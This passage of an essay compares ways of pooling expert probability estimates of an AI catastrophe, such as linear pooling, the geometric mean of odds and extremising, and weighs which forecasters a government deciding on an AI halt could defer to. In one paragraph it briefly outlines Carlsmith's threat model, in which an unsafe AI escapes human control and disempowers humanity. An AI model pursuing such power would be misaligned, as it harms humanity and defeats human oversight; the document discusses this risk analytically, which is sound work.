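Removing the expert at 50% lowers the linear pool to just below the 3% break-even, which changes the decision from halting to continuing. If the expert at 0.01% is removed instead, the geometric mean of odds rises just above the break-even, and the decision changes from continuing to halting. The median also rises above the break-even in that case, because the two middle estimates are then 1% and 10%.

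An equally weighted average, or linear pool, depends mostly on the highest estimates. It can never be lower than the highest estimate divided by the number of experts, so if one person on a panel of five answers 15%, the average is at least 3%, even if the other four answer zero.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to very low estimates. If the lowest expert changes her answer from one in 10,000 to one in a billion, the mean falls by a factor of ten. People probably can't tell those two probabilities apart by reflection, and both round to zero in ordinary conversation. An answer of exactly zero makes the whole average zero, whatever the others think. Seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave that answer. Analysts usually replace a zero with some small number, but the result then depends on which number they pick.

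The average depends as much on the make-up of the panel as on any one member's estimate. After eight weeks of debate in 2023, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. The linear pool of those two figures is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, which fall on either side of a 3% break-even. The organisers recruited equal numbers from each side, and nobody knows what the right proportion would be. If everyone on a panel held one of those two views, the linear pool would reach 3% once about 15% of the members were concerned, and the geometric mean of odds would reach it once about 61% were.

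### If the experts hold rival hypotheses

Suppose that exactly one of the five experts is right about the true chance of catastrophe, and the decision-maker has no idea which. The law of total probability then gives the answer. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that each expert is right, multiplied by that expert's estimate and added up:

⅕ × 0.01% + ⅕ × 0.1% + ⅕ × 1% + ⅕ × 10% + ⅕ × 50% = 12.2%.

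Averaging the estimates is called linear pooling. If some experts are more likely to be right than others, the decision-maker can use unequal weights instead of giving each estimate a weight of one fifth.

Comparing expected losses leads to the same choice. On the assumptions behind the 3% break-even, the experts' expected losses average 12.2C from continuing and 9.1C with a halt, where C is the cost of the halt. Halting is therefore better, even though three of the five experts would continue. Each of those three thinks the halt would waste at most about 1C, while the expert at 50% thinks it would save 15.7C. The other four experts average 2.8%, so a decision-maker who gives the expert at 50% only about a 0.5% chance of being right would still reach a pooled estimate of 3%.

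The linear pool is misleading if the experts are instead trying to measure the same thing and making random errors. Suppose the evidence, read correctly, supports a 1% chance, and two experts misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions, answering 0.1% and 9.2%. The linear pool of their answers is 4.6%, because the overestimate is many more percentage points from the truth than the underestimate. The geometric mean of their odds converts back to a probability of 1%.

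Experts on AI fit both descriptions to some degree. The two sides in the 2023 debate held rival hypotheses about what AI resembles, and averaging the logarithms of the odds does not produce a sensible compromise between them. But question wording affected the AI researchers' answers, which suggests that most people's estimates also contain a good deal of noise. An expert who estimates 10% may have already allowed for the possibility that her more optimistic colleagues are right.

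### If the experts have seen different evidence

Experts can also differ because they know different things. Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right way to combine estimates depends on how much information the experts share. If they all have the same information and interpret it differently, geometric pooling is a reasonable choice. If each has private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. They think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for combining opinions but not as a way to find the truth.

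In their example, each member of a panel of climate experts puts the chance of an event at 90%. If they all relied on the same data, the panel's estimate should also be 90%. If each expert started from a much lower figure and reached 90% through different evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one member, and its estimate should be higher than 90%. No average can produce that result, because the average of identical numbers is the same number.

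Multiplying works by finding how far each expert's evidence moved her from a shared starting point, then applying all the movements in turn. For the example panel, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point.

| Shared starting probability | Multiplicative pool of the panel |
|---|---|
| 50% | one in 9 billion |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.1% |

If the experts all started at 50%, four of the five have found evidence that AI is safe, and that evidence accumulates. If they started at 0.1%, the experts now at 10% and 50% must have found very strong evidence of danger, while the expert at 0.01% has found only moderate evidence of safety. Nobody knows what starting point real experts share, if they share one. Real experts also read many of the same papers, so multiplying their estimates would count the same evidence several times.

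In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg work out how much information geometric pooling loses. They imagine two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias and then toss it separately. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in 100. Pooling their beliefs geometrically gives the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 in 200. The pooled beliefs point in the right direction but reflect only half of the evidence, and with 50 people they would reflect only a fiftieth.

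The linear pool does well in the same example if the two people report only the chance that the next toss lands heads. They say about 70% and 30%, and the arithmetic mean is 50%, which is close to the frequency of heads in all 200 tosses. Linear pooling therefore works well when experts have watched large, separate samples of the same repeated event, but experts on AI catastrophe have no such samples.

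### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have tried to choose between the methods by listing properties a good pooling rule should have. One is external Bayesianity, which means that pooling the estimates and updating on new evidence give the same result in either order. The geometric mean of odds has this property, but the linear pool does not.

Suppose the panel learns something that all five experts agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert multiplies her odds by ten, and the estimates become 0.1%, 1%, 9.2%, 52.6% and 90.9%. Their linear pool is 30.8%. But if the decision-maker pools the original estimates first, to get 12.2%, and then multiplies the odds by ten, the result is 58.2%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 9.3% in either order. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can influence the result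 by choosing when to release information.

Critics of this argument reply that the discrepancy comes from holding the experts' weights fixed, when evidence should change them. Suppose the new information had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The expert at 50% then gave it a 27.5% chance of appearing, and the expert at 0.01% gave it about 5%. If the decision-maker reweights the experts by how well they predicted the news, the weight on the expert at 50% rises from 20% to 52%. The linear pool of the updated estimates is then 58.2%, the same as when the estimates are pooled before updating.

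External Bayesianity also applies only when everyone agrees how strongly the evidence supports each possibility, and real experts on AI do not agree on this. In the 2023 debate, sceptics and concerned participants would have drawn different lessons from the same tests.

Marginalisation is the property that favours linear pooling. A rule with this property gives the same total whether the experts' probabilities for separate outcomes are added before or after pooling. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% through an AI takeover and 0.1% through human misuse of AI, and another gives the same two figures the other way round. Both think the total chance is 10.1%. Linear pooling gives 5.05% for each route, which adds up to 10.1%. Logarithmic pooling of the three possible outcomes (takeover, misuse and no catastrophe) gives about 1.1% for each route and 2.2% in total. This total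 is below a 3% break-even, although both experts put the risk above it. If the experts had been asked only about catastrophe in general, logarithmic pooling would have given 10.1%.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved around 1980 that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that bases the pooled probability of an event solely on the experts' probabilities for that event and leaves an opinion unchanged when everyone shares it. McConway showed that the first of these requirements is equivalent to marginalisation. Geometric pooling is not the only externally Bayesian method. Dietrich and List explain that some rules whose weights vary with the experts' opinions also qualify, and that the extra conditions needed to single out geometric pooling are technical and not very compelling.

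According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the only pooling formula with both properties is the trivial one of adopting one expert's opinion and ignoring the rest. Some statisticians doubt that this matters, including Christian Genest and James Zidek, who wrote a classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argue that a pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one.

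Others think marginalisation is a defect. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man should ignore that professor's views on where Nixon lives. A rule that pools the answers about Nixon's address separately cannot use this information. Experts on AI give similar clues to their reliability when they explain their estimates, and a decision-maker who pools only the final numbers loses those clues.

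### Sevilla's case and Ord's reply

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has argued that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default, especially when some estimates are extreme. He relied partly on external Bayesianity and partly on a study of real forecasts, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014). In it, Satopää, Baron and colleagues pooled the answers of more than 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the median or the linear pool, though some more complex methods did better still.

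Sevilla also argued that the linear pool discards information from experts who give very low estimates. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the linear pool is 5.05%. If the insider instead says 0.01%, ten times lower, the linear pool is still about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. A critic objected that the example assumes the insider knows more, in which case she should get more weight under any method.

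The philosopher Toby Ord replied with examples in which the geometric mean of odds leads to bad decisions. In one, a person can take a certain prize worth 10 or a gamble that yields 500 if it succeeds. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, which is more than the certain prize. The geometric mean of odds, about 1%, makes it worth about 5. If the second expert lowers her estimate to one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds makes the gamble worse than the certain prize even when its payoff is 1,000 times larger. Ord thought this was crazy, because a 10% estimate from one of two credible experts should be enough to justify pursuing a payoff of 500,000.

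A halt decision has the same structure, with a large loss in place of the large prize. If catastrophe is bad enough, one credible expert who puts its probability at 10% gives a decision-maker a reason to halt, and another expert cannot cancel that reason by lowering their estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion. The argument depends on the first expert being credible, since anyone can give an estimate of 10%.

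Ord did not conclude that the linear pool is always right. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. The linear pool of their probabilities implies a lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505 years. The calculation should therefore be done separately for each expert's estimate and the results averaged. For expected losses, this gives the same result as the linear pool, because an expected loss is proportional to its probability.

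He also gave a case in which every average is wrong. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. Two of the players look at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Neither of them can hold the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two estimates is 50%, but the correct answer is 100%, and finding it requires knowing how the players reached their estimates.

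Sevilla agreed that the linear pool is right when the experts rely on mutually exclusive assumptions and the decision-maker does not know which are correct. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for experts who had already weighed all the considerations, though he was less confident in it than before. A decision-maker therefore has to judge which kind of expert gave the estimates, and the AI debate includes both.

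### Extremising

Extremising means moving a pooled estimate closer to 0% or 100%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give one reason to do this. Forecasters who know that they lack some of the relevant information keep their estimates close to 50%, so their average is too cautious given what the group knows collectively. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information.

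The correction has a drastic effect on small probabilities. The table applies two powers that forecasters have tried to the example panel.

| Power | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.7% | 0.001% |

With a power of 2.5, even a decision-maker who started from the linear pool would continue AI development at a break-even probability of 3%. The choice of power therefore matters as much as the choice of average, and the only way to choose a power is to check which one would have worked best on past questions.

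Choosing the power is difficult even where there are many past questions. One forecaster tested several methods on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and found that raising the geometric mean of odds to the power of 2.5 made it less accurate. Sevilla then tried 1.5 on recent questions and found an improvement. But by the site's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards, so a correction fitted to the earlier years would have been too strong for the later ones. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some power will always improve them, but it may not improve the next forecast. Nobody has a set of resolved questions about AI catastrophe from which to choose a power.

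The direction of the correction is also uncertain. Raising the odds to a power moves an estimate away from 50%, which makes sense if forecasters would say 50% with no evidence. Satopää and Ungar instead move the average away from the marginal mean, the value expected before seeing any forecaster's information. Someone who thinks the marginal mean for an AI catastrophe is 0.01% should read a pooled estimate of 1.0% as a sign that the experts have found evidence of danger. Extremising the odds away from 0.01% by a power of 1.5 raises the estimate to 9.4%, while extremising them away from 50% by the same power lowers it to 0.1%.

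Extremising is also less appropriate when forecasters have already shared what they know, as participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate had. There is little reason to think that their combined private evidence would support a more extreme estimate than their average.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much the method can matter with real answers. Bates entered it in a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI risk. The fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to cause a major change. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% chance that artificial general intelligence, if invented, escapes human control and causes a catastrophe.

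Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. They include people having strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and an unsafe system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Forty-two people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, estimated the probability of each step given the steps before it. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results.

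The low result comes from multiplication. If one of the six answers is 10%, the final probability cannot exceed 10%, even if the other five are 100%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, and thought the spread of results more important than any average.

The same survey produces very different figures when the answers are combined in other ways.

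| How the answers are combined | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean at each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Random mixtures of answers, then geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds gives both the lowest figure and one of the highest, depending on whether the estimates are averaged before or after the steps are multiplied. Most respondents gave high probabilities at each step, and answers close to 100% raise this mean just as answers close to zero lower it. Averaging before multiplying therefore gives 18.7%, and averaging afterwards gives 1.6% or 2.3%.

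One critic argued that, under Bates's own interpretation, the simulated results cannot support the 1.6%. If they represent different worlds that humanity might be living in, the law of total probability requires their arithmetic mean, which is 9.65%. That is almost the same as the 9.74% in the table, as expected, because the simulation draws each step's answer independently. Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for either average, and that the choice between them mattered less than the distribution. The choice mattered a great deal for the Future Fund, because 1.6% and 9.65% fall on opposite sides of its 3% mark.

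Another objection is that the random mixtures do not represent anyone's opinion. People who give a high probability at one step tend to give high probabilities at others, so multiplying each person's own answers generally produces a higher average than multiplying randomly mixed answers. Suppose one person says 90% at each of two steps and another says 10% at each. Their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 25%.

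The spread of survey answers may not show how much the risk varies across possible worlds. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks survival is a matter of chance, with even odds. Another might say 50% because she thinks AI is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly fatal, and cannot tell which. Only the second believes that the risk could be very low or very high, but Bates's method treats their answers the same way.

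### Do any tests cover rare events?

The evidence that the geometric mean of odds is more accurate comes from questions unlike the one about AI catastrophe. On the 847 Metaculus questions, it had an average Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The forecasts in that test ran only from 1% to 99%, and two of the example panel's five estimates are below that range. In a 1978 experiment, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two methods performed about equally well. All the estimates in that experiment were between 5% and 95%, where the methods hardly differ.

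The Metaculus result may also partly reflect users' tendency to overestimate the chance of the events they were asked about. A method that gives lower answers than the linear pool would look better for that reason alone. Logarithmic pooling would also look better if users were underconfident, because it generally gives more extreme results. Sevilla checked this by adjusting each average with the power that suited it best. The Brier scores were then identical, and the geometric mean of odds kept an advantage only under a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster heavily for giving a very low probability to something that happens.

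The choice of scoring rule favors one average over the other. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) links each way of scoring forecasts to a way of pooling them. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and a decision-maker wants the forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting one of them at random. That forecast is 30% under the Brier score (the linear pool) and 25% under the logarithmic score (the geometric mean of odds). A halt decision has its own penalties, which are the losses from an unnecessary halt and from a catastrophe that a halt would have prevented.

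Brier scores are also a poor test of small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will have an expected score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1%. That is about 70 times smaller than the gap between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus. Checking forecasts by counting events requires many questions. Among 500 independent questions, forecasts of 1% imply about five events and forecasts of 0.1% imply one event or none, so even a test of that size could easily be ambiguous. Rare events that people survive, such as major industrial accidents, could supply such questions, but a method that worked for them might not work for AI.

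## Which experts should a decision-maker defer to?

An equally weighted average treats every expert as equally likely to be right. A government could instead adopt the estimate of the group it considers best placed to judge, but the choice of group would settle the decision. At the 3% break-even used for the example panel, the median estimate from superforecasters in 2022 would favour continuing, while the medians from AI researchers in 2024 and safety leaders in 2026 would favour a halt. The political commentator Richard Hanania observes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but this field does not have one.

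A government can also lean towards one group without ignoring the others. A weighted average of the two sides' medians in the 2023 debate reaches 3% once the concerned side has about 15% of the weight. Anyone who wants to continue development by deferring to the sceptics therefore needs evidence that the sceptics are about six times as likely to be right.

### The candidates

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems and know most about how they work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, gives reasons for and against trusting them to foresee progress. A long study of political forecasting found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which seem even harder to predict. But progress in computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, as have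 some measures of AI performance, so researchers who know the trends can extend them. This supports trusting their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but whether a very capable system would escape human control is a separate question, and few of them specialise in it. AI Impacts reports that only 10.3% of respondents to its 2023 survey called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

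Safety researchers have spent years studying the risk of an AI catastrophe, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers are split evenly between those who put the risk at 0.1% and those who put it at 20%. If 2% of the first group and 40% of the second take up safety work, the field will have 10 members who say 0.1% and 200 who say 20%. Its median estimate will be 20%, even though the original 1,000 were evenly split. The field could also be this lopsided because most people who study the arguments closely find them convincing, and a survey of its members cannot distinguish the two explanations.

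Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the company Good Judgment adds highly accurate users of its public forecasting site to the pool, and that superforecasters kept their edge over several years of geopolitical questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust every published p(doom), but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they would give superforecasters' estimates more weight than AI experts' if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in past research. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also says that subject experts often forecast poorly, but adds that skill at superforecasting does not necessarily transfer from one domain to another. Extinction questions also lack the feedback that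 makes superforecasters good, because a forecaster who wrongly gives extinction a tiny probability will never receive a bad score for it.

Risk analysts, who estimate the chance of reactor accidents or asteroid strikes, have the most practice with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that, for asteroids, analysts count thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls with size, and extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large that is. For AI, there is no long count of small takeovers and no physical law that relates them to large ones, so analysts would have to rely on the same judgements as everyone else.

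Staff of AI companies see new systems before anyone outside does. They also depend on those companies for their income and professional standing.

### Interests and social pressure

Reporting a low risk gives regulators less reason to restrict an AI company, but reporting a high risk advertises the power of its products and may encourage licensing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Employees who own shares have a motive to think the company's AI is safe, while those on safety teams have a motive to think it is dangerous, because the danger makes their work matter more. An outsider therefore cannot tell, just from knowing that someone works for an AI company, whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

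Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the bias is upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to signal identity and commitment. They also suspect an upward bias among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Even if that bias exists, superforecasters gave the lowest median estimate of any group in the 2022 tournament.

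Some researchers instead feel pressure not to give high estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thinks vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent harms. A researcher whose colleagues share this view may avoid giving a high number even if she believes it.

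Financial incentives in forecasting tournaments can also distort estimates. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to pay participants, the 2022 tournament rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that now that the medians have been published, participants in a future tournament could do well by staying close to them. If estimates converge in the next tournament, that may reflect the payment rule more than new evidence.

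### Who answers the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American that many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, especially those asking respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard, and objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics.

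About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so in principle many others could have refused for the same reason as Dietterich. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have declined because they disliked questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

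Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that figure. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if people with that view had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would, by a rough calculation, make up about 23% of all the researchers contacted.

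This defence weakens the survey in another way. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as people who have studied it, either studying it doesn't change the typical estimate or 5% is what many people say when they mean "unlikely". AI Impacts describes the answers as rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried. Respondents only have to be honest for the survey to show that, but a decision-maker who defers to them also needs them to know something about the risk that he or she doesn't.

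### How a novice can judge between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives; the number of other experts who agree; credentials and the opinions of people who assess experts; signs of interest or bias; and track records.

Four of these do little to separate the groups in the AI dispute. A novice who cannot follow the arguments can still notice whether one side fails to answer the other, but both sides of the 2023 debate could summarise their opponents' case well. Credentials certify skill in building or studying AI, and no qualification exists for predicting AI catastrophes. Interests could bias estimates either way. On the number of experts who agree, Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to his testimony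 if they would believe whatever he said. Fifty-nine safety leaders from one professional network, who read and discuss the same work, therefore count as far fewer than 59 independent opinions.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. A decision-maker can't check extinction forecasts this way, and so has to judge forecasters by their success on other questions.

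Adam Elga, another philosopher, gave a precise account of deference in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). To treat someone as an expert is to adopt her probability as one's own. If P is the decision-maker's probability and H is a hypothesis, then

P(H, given that the expert's probability for H is x) = x.

A decision-maker should adopt an expert's probability unchanged only if he has no relevant information that she lacks. If he does, Elga says he should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would give if she had that information too. A government in 2026 knows how fast AI has progressed since 2022, and the participants in that year's tournament did not. By Elga's rule, it should ask what they would have estimated had they known this, rather than adopt their old estimates unchanged.

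Elga also considered disagreements between peers, people whom one considers equally likely to be right. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Neither should favour her own judgement merely because it is hers. The weight each person deserves depends on how reliable one expected her to be before learning her answer. By this rule, a government has to decide how much to trust safety researchers and superforecasters before it looks at their estimates. It cannot dismiss the researchers because 25% sounds hysterical, or the superforecasters because 0.38% sounds complacent.

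That advice is hard to follow in a dispute as broad as the one over AI. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and many related moral questions. Each can reasonably deny that the other is a peer, because she thinks the other is wrong about the related questions too. Sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 debate also disagreed about related matters, including which past events AI resembles and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. A government with its own opinions on those matters will think more highly of the side that shares them.

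### Weighting experts by test questions

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their measured performance. Besides the questions that matter, an analyst asks each expert about quantities in the same field whose true values the analyst knows and the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

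The analyst then scores the answers for accuracy and informativeness. If the expert judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall outside her range about once in ten questions. Someone whose ranges were right would miss five or more of ten questions only about once in 600 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for that many misses. The accuracy score measures how plausibly luck explains an expert's misses. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert cannot do well by making every range enormous. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives zero weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, and uses the weights in a linear pool.

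In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Most of the improvement came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were still somewhat more accurate. Cooke was judging his own method, but he and Colson tested it on questions that had not contributed to the weights.

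Weighting experts by their answers to test questions works for AI catastrophe only if the questions measure the right skill. If an analyst asked about next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported AI accidents, a cut-off for weak performers could exclude someone who is poor at predicting benchmarks but right about whether advanced AI can be controlled.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster?

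Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot identify people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score.

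The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in a forecaster's score comes from luck in which uncertain events occur. If F and G answer the same questions, they have the same luck, and it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Their scores then differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%.

On a question with true probability p below 1%, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is

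p ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.99).

On the questions where F and G differ, F's advantage averages 0.0025 over all values of p from 0 to 1%. Its average over all questions is 0.000025, because F and G differ on only one question in 100. If d is the average advantage over all questions and s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one question, F has a 95% chance of being ahead after about (1.645 × s / d)² questions.

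| Questions that F and G answer | Average advantage (d) | Random variation (s) | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.71 | about 2 billion |
| The same questions, all probabilities | 0.000025 | 0.005 | about 110,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 1,100 |

The first row exceeds Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they calculated only how the number grows as G's minimum shrinks and left out the constants. The last row is approximate because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen, and 1,500 events would be safer. Having forecasters answer the same questions also reduces the number of forecasts needed under the Brier score, from a trillion to roughly 100,000.

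Detecting a larger exaggeration would take fewer forecasts. In another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, one forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that another puts at one in a million. Suppose both answered 300 independent questions of that kind. If the first forecaster were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. If even one did happen, it would be strong evidence against the second forecaster's estimates.

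Overestimates of rare events can be detected in principle, but existing forecasting records are rarely suited to this. By 2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. At that pace, answering a thousand questions would take about 80 years, and many of them would not concern rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a range of estimates does best by reporting the mean, which can be far above the median. But the mean is the right number to use when deciding whether to halt, for the same reason that the linear pool is right when experts hold rival hypotheses.

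### Would the skill carry over to AI?

People who pass a test on other rare events may still misjudge AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an accurate election forecaster who predicted an alien landing within a year would convince nobody, because skill at forecasting elections gives little reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings. Someone who forecasts dam failures can start from the number of dams that have failed, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

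Good average performance can also hide errors in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters expected, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

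Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities near 0 and 100%, and that experts are sometimes miscalibrated within their own fields (*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*). This is a reason to expect survey respondents who seldom use probabilities to overestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe somewhat. But it applies only if such a catastrophe is unlikely, which is what the experts disagree about.

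AI may also be a field where the usual forecasting skill fails. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a late 2026 blog post, forecasters normally win by taking a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly. In AI, those who relied on a large theoretical idea, such as the steady improvement of models with more computing power, may have done better. The post's recent example is the 5% chance that leading forecasters gave in summer 2026 to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Some experts it describes don't think the method failed. They argue that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so forecasters may have made one mistake that affected many questions, and could do better in future.

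If the superforecasters' error was a one-off piece of bad luck, their low estimates of catastrophe lose little credibility. If it came from relying on base rates, the same habit may have lowered their extinction estimates, because the sceptics in the 2023 debate also argued from how slowly the world usually changes.

### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions. Four concerned AI capabilities, and three of those were about the benchmark tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

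| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they reflect a single surprise about the speed of progress, the ratio is nearer 2.5. Either way, a decision-maker who began with equal trust in the two groups should now trust the experts more on the speed of progress. A government would need the opposite, six-to-one trust in the sceptics, to continue at a 3% break-even.

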